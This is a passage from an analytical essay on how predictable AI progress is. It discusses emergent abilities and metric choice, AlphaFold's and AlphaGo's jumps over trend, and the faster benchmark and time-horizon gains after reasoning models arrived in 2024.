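The same report describes a case where extrapolation failed. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model judges a bet by the odds at the time rather than by the outcome. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The report also gives no advance prediction for the bar exam, the qualifying exam for American lawyers, on which GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% and GPT-4 around the top 10%.

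### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concludes that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. If this is right, further scaling could bring abilities that no existing model shows any sign of.

GPT-3's addition was a leading example of an ability that seemed to appear suddenly. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* describes performance as flat and approximately random up to 13 billion parameters. This is an overstatement, since the 13-billion-parameter model already solved more than half of the two-digit sums, and its three-digit score was about 80 times what guessing would give.

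Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), instead attributed the jumps to how researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all ten must be right, and errors are independent. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it solves the problem with probability p^10. It therefore solves 0.1% of problems at 50% accuracy per step, 3% at 70%, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 70% adds only about 3 percentage points to the final score, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 55.

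This also connects emergence to the scaling laws. If the average loss per token is L, the probability of a correct token is about e^(−L), and the average score on a task that requires K correct tokens in a row is about e^(−KL). The negative logarithm of that score is about K times the loss, so it follows a power law if the loss does. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval has the same form.

Quanta Magazine reported that the GPT-3 models improved gradually with size on addition problems when the three researchers gave partial credit for correct digits. The researchers also made the abilities of image-processing networks appear to jump by choosing a harsh enough metric. Schaeffer stated the conclusion strongly to Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

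We can roughly check this with Brown and colleagues' scores. If we treat a three-digit sum as three independent and equally hard digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score. That gives 11% for the smallest model, 21% at 6.7 billion parameters, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. This curve is far more gradual than the original, but it still steepens. The first fiftyfold increase in size adds about 9 points, and the next doubling adds 23. Carrying makes the digits neither independent nor equally hard, so measuring accuracy per digit directly is better evidence than these estimates. Still, all-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to explain the whole jump.

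### Replies to the metric argument

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether jumps still appear when the metric changes. They tracked performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam benchmark, using many closely spaced versions of their models saved during training. Besides accuracy, they used two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). On all three measures, performance was flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. They propose defining an emergent ability by loss instead of model size, as one that appears only in models whose loss is low enough.

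That is good evidence that at least some thresholds are real. It is less useful as a warning, because researchers learn where a threshold is only after a model crosses it.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) points out that multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities that models give to the wrong options. A model might raise the probability of the right answer from 4% to 10% and still choose wrongly, because the probability of one wrong answer rose from 5% to 12%. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change too, and the loss on ordinary text contains little information about that.

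Another reply is that people need whole answers. An invoice with one wrong digit in the total is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. Partial credit shows that an ability was developing, but the practical effect still arrives when complete answers become reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues may be right about what causes the jump in scores, even if usefulness still jumps. Their argument matters mainly for forecasting, since a gradual measure could give warning.

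It probably would not have done so in 2020. For three-digit addition, we can use the formula that OpenAI later applied to GPT-4, replacing the average over problems with the overall score. OpenAI trained all eight models on the same amount of text, so compute is roughly proportional to model size.

| Models used for the fit | Predicted score for GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| The six smallest | 3% |
| All seven smaller models | 10% |
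| Only the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models | 82% |
| Actual score | 80.4% |

The last fit is almost perfect, but a forecaster would have had to discard five of the seven data points and trust a line through the other two. Nothing in the data available beforehand justified that. A transformation that makes a curve look smooth afterwards helps forecasters only if they know, before the result, to use that transformation and which part of the curve to extend.

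### Forecasting task scores since 2025

Average performance across many tasks is fairly easy to predict from scale. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 36 model sizes across five orders of magnitude of compute and found that overall performance on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, roughly followed an S-curve.

Performance on individual tasks is much harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task scores, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a straight line against loss only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could also alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity but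 doesn't remove it.

The same review describes a more encouraging result: models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their architectures differ. The training data matters a great deal, as Minerva's mathematical training showed. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that different training data can produce different task scores for the same compute. Outsiders usually don't know what data a laboratory used, so even a reliable relationship between loss and ability would help them less than it would help the laboratory.

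Some recent methods predict accuracy without a simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy on a task from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's predictions for 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. This is impressive, but a method with an average error of two points can still be far off on a single task, and people notice that kind of error as a surprise.

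### Luck in the training run

Some of the unpredictability may come from randomness in training rather than from the forecasting methods. Training starts from random parameter values, and two runs that differ only in these values can end up with different abilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied this in small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Repeating the whole training would have taken too much compute, so the researchers reset only the top layer and continued training, 80 times for each mixture of data. Near the model size at which an ability emerges, most runs either learned the task or failed, so their scores formed two clusters.

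Larger models succeed more often, so the average score can rise smoothly with size even though each run either succeeds or fails. Suppose a run scores 25% if it fails and 60% if it succeeds. As the chance of success rises from 10% to 50% to 90%, the average score rises from 28.5% to 42.5% to 56.5%, yet hardly any run scores near 42.5%. A company that trains one very large model gets only one of these runs. A forecast for that model should therefore give a probability of success, since a point estimate between the two scores is almost sure to be wrong.

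*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar randomness in timing. It used the Pythia models, which have ten training runs for each size and many saved versions of each run. Abilities appeared sharply when a model learned which earlier words to draw on for the task, and the timing differed between runs. All of these models had 410 million parameters or fewer, and the Qwen models were not much bigger, so the results may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger. The Qwen paper suggests that abilities compete for limited capacity in small models, and that sufficiently large models may learn them all.

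A sudden change isn't always unpredictable, either. Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and many researchers think they contribute to few-shot learning. They form rather abruptly during training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) nevertheless gives a formula for when this happens:

U = e^α B^β C^γ

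Here U is the number of training updates before the heads emerge, B is the number of texts the model processes in each update, C is the length of each text, and the exponents come from fitting earlier runs. The timing still varied somewhat between runs, but researchers know what to look for with this one mechanism and can estimate when it will appear. For most abilities that matter to users, nobody has identified the mechanism, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

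### Whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity

GPT-3's loss followed the trend with model size, and its average benchmark performance departed from the trend only slightly. Its accuracy on complete answers to arithmetic problems jumped well above the trend. A fit to all seven smaller models gives 10% for three-digit addition, but GPT-3 scored 80%. Even given what we now know about the metric, most of that gap is a departure from the trend rather than forecaster error.

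GPT-3 looks more like a jump when progress is measured against time, because OpenAI increased model size so quickly. On LAMBADA, the best score rose from 49% in October 2016 to 68.0% just before GPT-3, a gain of about 0.8 log-odds units in some three and a half years. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, a further gain of 1.1 units, which puts it roughly four or five years ahead at the earlier rate. Without them, it scored 76.2%, which was less than two years ahead. The earlier trend is uncertain because it rests on only two scores, but even the higher estimate is well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

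So the jump over time came mostly from a decision to spend more, together with a new way of using the model. Finnveden calls GPT-3 arguably an example of sudden spending causing a sudden gain in performance. Someone who knew OpenAI's plans in early 2020 and trusted the scaling laws could have predicted the loss closely and the average scores fairly well, but would probably still have expected GPT-3 to get most three-digit sums wrong.

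## AlphaFold and AlphaGo: new methods in a single field

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, succeeded mainly because of new methods, whereas GPT-3 was largely a known method at a much larger size. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built both AlphaFold and AlphaGo. Each was far ahead of its competitors in one field but had little immediate effect on progress elsewhere.

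### Proteins, CASP and the GDT score

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function depends largely on that shape. The sequence is easy to read from DNA, but working out the shape can take years in a laboratory. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reports about 180 million known sequences but only about 170,000 known shapes. In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence should fully determine the shape, so in principle a computer could predict the shape from the sequence. But a typical protein could take perhaps 10^300 shapes, far too many for a computer to try them all.

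In the early 1990s researchers reported rapid progress on the problem, but some may have "predicted" structures they already knew. To settle such doubts, John Moult and other scientists started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) in 1994, a blind contest held every two years. The organisers gather proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to solve, and publish only the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to submit their models. Assessors who don't know the teams' identities then compare the models with the laboratory structures. The hardest proteins, called free-modelling targets, have no detectable relative with a known structure to use as a template. Even the easier targets are harder on average than a recent structure picked at random, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

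The main score is GDT_TS, or GDT for short. The assessors lay the model over the real structure and find the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A model with 30%, 55%, 80% and 95% of its amino acids within the four distances scores 65. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain that a score of about 20 is close to random, 50 means that the overall shape is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. Moult considers a score of about 90 competitive with laboratory methods.

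### Progress before AlphaFold

At the first CASP, predictions for the hardest targets were essentially random. After the second, in 1996, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Scores improved until about 2002 and then barely moved for more than a decade, and some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem.

Evolutionary data ended the stagnation. If a mutation changes one amino acid, a neighbour that touches it often changes too over the generations, so that the two still fit together. Researchers can line up thousands of related proteins from different species and look for positions that vary together, which are probably in contact. For years this worked badly because two positions that don't touch each other may still vary together if both touch a third. From around 2010, statistical methods could separate these indirect links from direct ones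 by considering all the pairs at once.

The effect was visible in CASP's separate category for predicting contacts. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) reports that the share of predicted contacts that were real had stayed at or slightly above 20% for many years. CASP's website gives the best team's share as 27% in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. The improvement extended beyond one exceptional team, since 26 methods in 2016 beat the best method of 2014.

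### AlphaFold in 2018

DeepMind first entered the CASP competition in 2018 (CASP13) and took first place. On free-modelling targets, the best models from any team averaged 65.7, up from 52.9 in 2016. AlphaFold produced the best model for only about a third of all targets, though its lead was larger on the harder ones.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a protein researcher who also competed that year, estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that the advance was 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016, or roughly two contests' worth of progress in one. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, had improved by almost exactly the average gain, so the rest was AlphaFold's lead over the field.

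The contests are two years apart, so 1.8 contests' worth of progress equals 3.6 years' worth. AI Impacts' measure subtracts the two years between contests, which makes the jump 1.6 years.

AlQuraishi warns readers to take his baseline "with a mountainful of salt", and the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Scores had been roughly flat for the ten years before 2012, so including those years lowers the earlier rate of progress and makes the 2018 jump look larger. But he also notes that the gain from 2014 to 2016 was about as large in points as the gain in 2018. Measured against that gain, AlphaFold was not ahead of the trend. The 2016 advance came from academic groups and made few headlines, if any, but specialists had noticed it. Abriata and Dal Peraro, in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, called the period "2 consecutive huge transformations".

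### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

Two years later, at CASP14, DeepMind entered an almost completely new system, AlphaFold 2. Its median GDT was 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the free-modelling ones. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, counts it as the best on 88 of 97 targets. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), finds only four on which another group scored higher. The margin on the free-modelling targets was also very large. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84 on the TM-score, a similar measure that runs from 0 to 1, and the runner-up, David Baker's group, averaged 0.61, according to *Protein Structure Prediction*.

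While the contest was still running, one assessor remarked that the anonymous group 427 was either close to solving the problem or cheating. The organisers included as a target a protein whose structure Lupas's laboratory had failed to solve for almost a decade, so no one could have copied the answer. Group 427's prediction was accurate enough for the laboratory to solve the structure from its old data.

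Scores on free-modelling targets rose by 12.8 points from 2016 to 2018, and then by 21.3 points to AlphaFold 2's 87.0. The comparison is rough because the first two scores average the best models from any team, while the last is one system's median. If the 12.8-point gain equals 1.8 contests' worth of progress at the earlier rate, that rate was about 7.1 points per contest, or 3.6 a year.

| Earlier rate | Points a year | Jump in 2018 | Jump in 2020 |
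|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, 2012 to 2016 | 3.6 | 1.6 years | 4.0 years |
| Gain between the previous two contests | About 6.4 | About 0 | 1.3 years |
| Near-standstill (an invented rate) | 1 | 10.8 years | 19.3 years |

Only the near-standstill rate produces a jump of ten years, AI Impacts' threshold. That rate is a poor baseline for 2020, because the field had by then advanced quickly for two contests in a row. The other rows give one to four years, which seems small for such a surprising result. The GDT scale partly explains this. In log-odds, the 1.3 years becomes 2.7, and even a perfect model would be unlikely to score 100, because the laboratory structures contain errors too. GDT also doesn't measure how much more useful a model becomes once it is good enough to replace an experiment.

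CASP reports that accuracy on easier targets, where teams can start from a related structure, improved twice as much from 2014 to 2018 as in the previous ten years. At the earlier rate, that improvement would have taken 20 years, so accuracy was 16 years ahead of the old trend before AlphaFold 2 existed. The gain was spread over two contests and many teams, so it looks more like a change in the rate of progress than a single jump.

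In 2018 AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend including AlphaFold continued, the average score on hard targets might reach about 85 in four years. AlphaFold 2 reached that score in two. His forecast in effect extended the trend line, so the miss was mostly a departure from trend rather than forecaster error. He had also given a sensible reason to expect less progress than the trend implied, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

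His expectation for fine detail was much further off. He recalls thinking that scores above 90 on most targets would not come until the late 2020s, but AlphaFold 2 exceeded 90 on about two-thirds of them in 2020. He never wrote that forecast down, so it is weaker evidence than the first. DeepMind quotes the biologist Venki Ramakrishnan as saying that the advance came decades before many in the field would have predicted, but that is also weaker evidence than a written forecast.

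### Where the jump came from

The evolutionary data was public and visibly growing. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 170,000 laboratory structures, which were also public. Lupas and colleagues credit decades of work and many billions of dollars of public money for the data that made the breakthrough possible.

Much of the deep-learning groundwork was public as well. The contacts between a protein's amino acids can be written as a grid of ones and zeros, so a network designed for images can learn to fill it in. Jinbo Xu's group built the first major system of this kind in 2016. A few weeks before the 2018 results came out, Xu published a version that predicted the distances between amino acids, which give more information than whether they touch, and some researchers expected him to win. Zhang's group still used plain contacts but had much better software for turning them into a structure.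 AlQuraishi thinks the two groups together knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold. They didn't combine their methods because they were competing.

AlphaFold's own contribution in 2018 was to use the whole probability distribution over each distance, where Xu had kept only the most likely value. DeepMind combined these distributions into a smooth function whose minimum was the predicted structure, then used a standard algorithm to minimize it. AlQuraishi attributes about half of the improvement to such simple ideas and half to the engineering of the network.

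An outsider was much less likely to foresee the 2020 architecture. Earlier systems reduced the related sequences to summary statistics before feeding them to the network. AlphaFold 2 kept the sequences, selected the informative ones, estimated distances, used the estimates to select again, and repeated this many times. Another module then adjusted the structure directly in three dimensions. DeepMind trained the system end to end, tuning all the parameters together to improve the final structure. Training this way also discourages contradictions, whereas a network that learns only to predict distances can put point A 4 ångströms from B, B 4 from C, and A 20 from C, which is impossible in any real structure.

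End-to-end prediction was a known idea, but the evidence for it looked bad. AlQuraishi had built such a system, and it did poorly in 2018. A review from January 2020, *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*, says that such systems may be on the horizon but are "still immature". DeepMind's entry was ready within months. The precision of contact predictions had tracked the previous advance, but it did not noticeably improve between 2018 and 2020, so it gave no sign of this one.

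DeepMind's team was also an advantage. In 2018 about ten people there beat dozens of academic groups, whose researchers probably numbered in the low hundreds. The academic groups kept their discoveries to themselves until each contest ended, so they learned from one another only once every two years, and they had almost no professional software engineers. DeepMind's researchers could share results all the time. Computing power mattered less than one might expect. Training AlphaFold 2 took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks, which DeepMind calls modest by the standards of large AI models. Outsiders could not easily have predicted DeepMind's arrival, but after 2018 everyone in the field knew about it.

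### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one. Less than two years earlier, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, had told Wired that he didn't like making predictions but that computers might need another ten years to beat a top professional on equal terms.

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number of stones measures the gap between the players. In August 2008 the program MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap. Zen won with four stones in March 2012, and Crazy Stone also won with four in March 2014. Programs therefore closed the gap by about 0.9 stones a year between 2008 and 2014. At that rate the last four stones would have taken until late 2018, so AlphaGo arrived about two and a half years ahead of the trend. Coulom's guess of 2024 was more than five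 years later than the trend implied, so most of his miss was forecaster error.

But this trend rests on a few exhibition games against different opponents. Someone who looked only at 2012 to 2014 would have seen no progress, and could reasonably have been as pessimistic as Coulom.

AlphaGo also used far more hardware than its rivals. On DeepMind's Elo ratings from late 2015, Crazy Stone was rated 1929, AlphaGo on a single machine with eight graphics processors 2890, and AlphaGo on many machines with 176 graphics processors 3140. The extra machines therefore account for 250 points of a 1,211-point lead. With just one graphics processor, AlphaGo's rating fell to about 2180, about 250 points above Crazy Stone. Excluding the gain from extra hardware, AlphaGo's lead was between 250 and 960 points, depending on how much hardware one considers normal. A 250-point lead means winning about four games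 in five, and a 960-point lead means winning about 249 in 250.

AlphaGo's new part was a pair of neural networks that guided a kind of search Go programs already used. One network picked out promising moves, and the other estimated who was ahead. In 2014, researchers had already published networks that predicted experts' moves well. As with proteins, a specialist could have seen the main ingredient a year or two in advance, without knowing how far a large team would take it.

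### Whether low investment explains the jumps

Protein structure prediction and Go both suited the methods of the time. Each had a clear numerical goal and plenty of data, which came from laboratories for AlphaFold and from recorded games and self-play for AlphaGo. Techniques that had matured elsewhere, especially in image recognition, had just started to work on both problems. A large, coordinated team also took on each problem, in a field where it had few or no competitors of its kind.

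This suggests that jumps are most likely where investment has been low. If few people have worked on a problem, many easy improvements remain, and a well-funded newcomer can make them all at once. Go fits this pattern, since AlQuraishi says that only a handful of researchers worked on it. LAMBADA and MATH fit too, since few people had seriously attempted either test before scores rose sharply.

Lack of investment is a weaker explanation for proteins. Hundreds of people had worked on the problem for decades, and the public had paid billions for the data. The field did lack investment in large-scale machine learning. Drug companies had an obvious interest in protein structures, yet AlQuraishi says they spent virtually nothing on methods for predicting them. So the explanation holds only if "investment" means spending on the particular method that turned out to work, which is easier to identify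 afterwards. The academic advance of 2016 also counts against the explanation, because that advance was about as large in points as the 2018 one and involved no rich newcomer.

Low investment in a field also doesn't predict when a jump will come. In 2020 the prediction of protein complexes, in which several proteins fit together, made little progress, and methods for refining rough models seemed to have stalled. A proper test would count the neglected fields that a strong team entered and measure how often progress jumped. We can't estimate that rate from Go and proteins, because people remember those fields for their jumps.

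### After AlphaFold 2

By the next contest, in 2020, other groups had passed AlphaFold's 2018 level. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that automatic servers, some open to the public, did about as well as the best entries of 2018. AlphaFold 2 soon had well-known rivals too, including RoseTTAFold and ESMFold, which *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* lists beside it. The old trend could not resume on single proteins, because GDT scores above 90 had little room to improve.

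In December 2020 AlQuraishi, an outsider, anticipated the progress on protein complexes that followed. He observed that DeepMind preferred problems with a clear score and plenty of data, named complexes as the obvious next one, and expected them to be easier than single proteins had been. At the 2022 contest, the accuracy of predicted contacts between the proteins in a complex almost doubled, and overall accuracy rose by a third. In 2024 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which extended the approach to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlQuraishi had been more doubtful about small molecules, where the data was worse and much of it belonged to companies. He also thought DeepMind probably wouldn't be able to predict the process by which a protein folds, as opposed to its final shape, for at least five years, because there was almost no experimental data to learn from and no agreed score.

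## Reasoning models and the change in the rate of progress

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Within months, scores were rising faster on tests of mathematics, programming and science. This change was broader than the one AlphaFold brought about. AlphaFold transformed one field but left the rest of AI much as it was.

### What changed in late 2024

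Reasoning models go through a large amount of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes an attempt, and the program compares the final answer with the known one or, for coding tasks, runs tests on the code. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy, so a developer can repeat this on a vast number of problems, but only where success can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is too vague or too slow to confirm.

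The other change is that models use more computing when they answer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so one way to apply more calculation to a hard question is to have the model write more tokens before answering. Minerva already did this in 2022 by generating 64 answers and taking the most common one, but it started each attempt from scratch. A reasoning model can find a mistake partway through an attempt and try a different approach.

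Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is a loose label, because these changes all arrived within a few months of each other. Pairs of similar models suggest how much the new training added. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, less than four weeks later. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7. Alibaba released a "thinking" and an ordinary version of one Qwen3 model in July 2025, and the thinking version scores 5.7 points higher. But Google's first attempt, a thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scores only 1 point higher than the ordinary version released the month before. So the new training sometimes added about as much as a year of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year.

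### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, its own mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight candidate trends to each measure. Three were a single straight line, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), and a line that could bend once, at whichever date best fit the data. The other five steepen continuously, ranging from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola. None of those five could flatten out, so the test mainly compared steady progress with accelerating progress.

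Epoch AI compared the candidates by fitting each one to only the early data, such as the ECI up to June 2024, and measuring how far its predictions were from the later scores. It then added the next data point, refitted each candidate, and repeated this until the end of the data. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits the past closely but predicts badly.

More frequent releases could also be mistaken for faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, one of which fills in daily values between record-setting models, and the broad conclusions held in all four. It also checked whether leaving out a single model or a block of days changed which curve ranked first.

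There was strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, and fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models worked best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But fitting that line requires data from some reasoning models. The method's success therefore shows that early reasoning models were a good guide to later ones, not that anyone could have predicted the first.

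Epoch AI could not determine the shape of the acceleration. If the trend is two straight lines, progress sped up once and is now steady at the new rate, but if it is an exponential or a hyperbola, progress is still speeding up. These curves give similar forecasts over the six months that Epoch AI mainly tested, but very different ones over five years.

WeirdML was the exception: a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the rate of progress. Still, the three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Progress on other kinds of work may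 not have accelerated as much, or at all.

### The size of the jump

Before o1-mini, the highest score on the ECI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0, from 20 June 2024. In the September 2026 table, o1-mini scores 136.6, and the full version of o1, released on 17 December, scores 142.7. We can measure the jump with AI Impacts' formula, which divides the gain by the earlier rate and subtracts the time that passed. At 6 points a year, this gives

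- o1-mini: 6.64/6 − 0.23 = 0.9 years
- o1: 12.67/6 − 0.49 = 1.6 years

The second figure includes the first, since both count from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The earlier rate and the scores are both uncertain. The ranges below come from Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two OpenAI models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because Epoch AI fixes its score at 130 to set the scale.

| Earlier rate, in points a year | o1-mini, years ahead | o1, years ahead |
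|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 (0.8 to 2.4) | 3.7 (3.1 to 4.1) |
| 6 | 0.9 (0.3 to 1.1) | 1.6 (1.3 to 1.8) |
| 8 | 0.6 (0.1 to 0.8) | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.2) |

The 3-point rate is what someone in summer 2024 would have found by drawing a line between two record-holders, GPT-4 from March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's 6-point rate comes from a longer series that includes ordinary models released after o1-mini. GPT-4's score is poorly known. If its true score was at the bottom of its interval, the rate up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a little over 7, so 8 is high but not absurd.

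On any of these assumptions, o1 was one to four years ahead. That is similar to AlexNet or AlphaFold 2 and far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. o1-mini alone is weak evidence of a jump, because its score lies inside the 90% band that Epoch AI draws around the trend for ordinary models. On that date, the band ran from about 127 to 138. o1's score was 3.5 points above the band.

However, ordinary models also seem to have sped up before o1-preview came out. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by 10 points, or about 11 a year, by the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The 6-point trend is an average of a nearly flat year and a fast one. This fits Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which dated a 90% acceleration to April 2024, although it dated a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October. If the true rate was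 11 points a year by mid-2024, o1 was only about eight months ahead of trend, and the later rise to 14 points a year was modest.

This reading is doubtful because GPT-4's interval is wide, and a lower score within it would remove most of the flat year. In the pairs of models, reasoning training also added several points by itself. The acceleration probably came partly from reasoning models and partly from improvements already under way, but ten record-setting ordinary models are too few to tell how much each contributed.

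### Why a change of slope does more damage

On 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was about 5 points above its line for other models. A forecaster who kept using the line for other models would have underestimated reasoning models by about 5 points at that date, and by another 8 points for each year after it.

| Time since the break | Jump alone | Slope change alone | Both together | Both, in years of earlier progress |
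|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 points | 8 points | 13 points | 2.2 |
| 3 years | 5 points | 24 points | 29 points | 4.8 |
| 5 years | 5 points | 40 points | 45 points | 7.5 |

After about seven and a half months, the change of slope has caused as much error as the jump, and after five years it has caused eight times as much. The five-year row assumes that both lines stay straight, which nobody can know, but any lasting difference in rate makes the error grow in the same way.

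The error in a forecast date also grows in proportion to how far the target score is above today's. If progress runs at 14 points a year instead of the forecast 6, a score 30 points above today's arrives in just over two years instead of five, so the forecast is nearly three years late. For a score 60 points away, it is almost six years late. The error from the random shocks in Farmer and Lafond's model grows more slowly, because the shocks partly cancel. When the forecast runs four times as long, that error only doubles, while the error from a wrong slope quadruples. Bad luck in the short run therefore need not ruin a ten-year forecast, whose accuracy depends almost entirely on the slope.

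AI Impacts' method would record very little of this speedup, because it soon switches to the faster trend. A speedup that would leave the old forecast 7.5 years behind after five years never produces a ten-year jump all at once.

### When the new slope became visible

Using today's scores, we can check when the faster rate would have become statistically detectable. By April 2025, four reasoning models had each set a new high among reasoning models, and a straight line through their scores rises by 15.6 points a year, with a standard error of 2.9. That slope is well above 6 points a year, but four models are too few to estimate the noise well, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. Adding o3-pro in June lowers the slope to 14.4 and the standard error to 2.1, and the difference becomes significant.

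This depends a lot on o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than o1. If the line starts at o1, the slope is only about 10 and doesn't clearly exceed 6 until October 2025. So it took between nine months and a year to tell the new slope from noise, and people at the time had fewer benchmark results than the September 2026 table contains. The jump was easier to see, since Epoch AI's 90% bands for the two kinds of model no longer overlap from about mid-February 2025.

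It is harder to say who foresaw the change, because entrants in the forecasting contests predicted scores on certain dates, not changes in the rate of progress. Extrapolating the ECI could not have predicted the date or size of the change, but the methods behind it were easier to see in advance. Minerva had shown in 2022 that working step by step and spending more computing on each question both improved results in mathematics. Reinforcement learning had long worked well in games, where, as in mathematics, a program can check the result. A specialist might have expected the combination to work without knowing when somebody would manage it at scale, and could have known roughly as much about AlphaGo in 2014.

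Most of the miss on these measures in forecasts made before September 2024 was a real departure from the trend. That excuse gets weaker with each new release for forecasts made from the second half of 2025 onward, because by then anyone who looked could see the new, faster trend. Forecasters who predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one were choosing to expect a slowdown.

### Time horizons after 2025

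METR's time horizon shows a similar change in the rate of progress, in more concrete units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on it, estimated a doubling time of about seven months and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a person 4 minutes, o1 could complete 40-minute tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, could complete 12-hour tasks. On average, the time horizon doubled every 6.4 months between GPT-4 and o1, and every 3.3 months between o1 and Opus 4.6. Extending the seven-month trend from o1 would have given a forecast of about 2.6 hours for Opus 4.6 instead of 12.

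These figures are rough because METR has changed its task set over the years. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a similar rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, based on METR's November 2026 update. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. A forecast at the original rate would be three times too low after one year and about 30 times too low after three. The LEAP panel's median forecasts in spring 2026 roughly followed the original rate.

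Opus 4.6 was also approaching 16 hours, the length above which METR considered its tasks unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations for the November update. Newsroom America reports that these include much longer and more open-ended tasks. The times humans would take on the longest tasks are estimates. Faisal reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a working week long.

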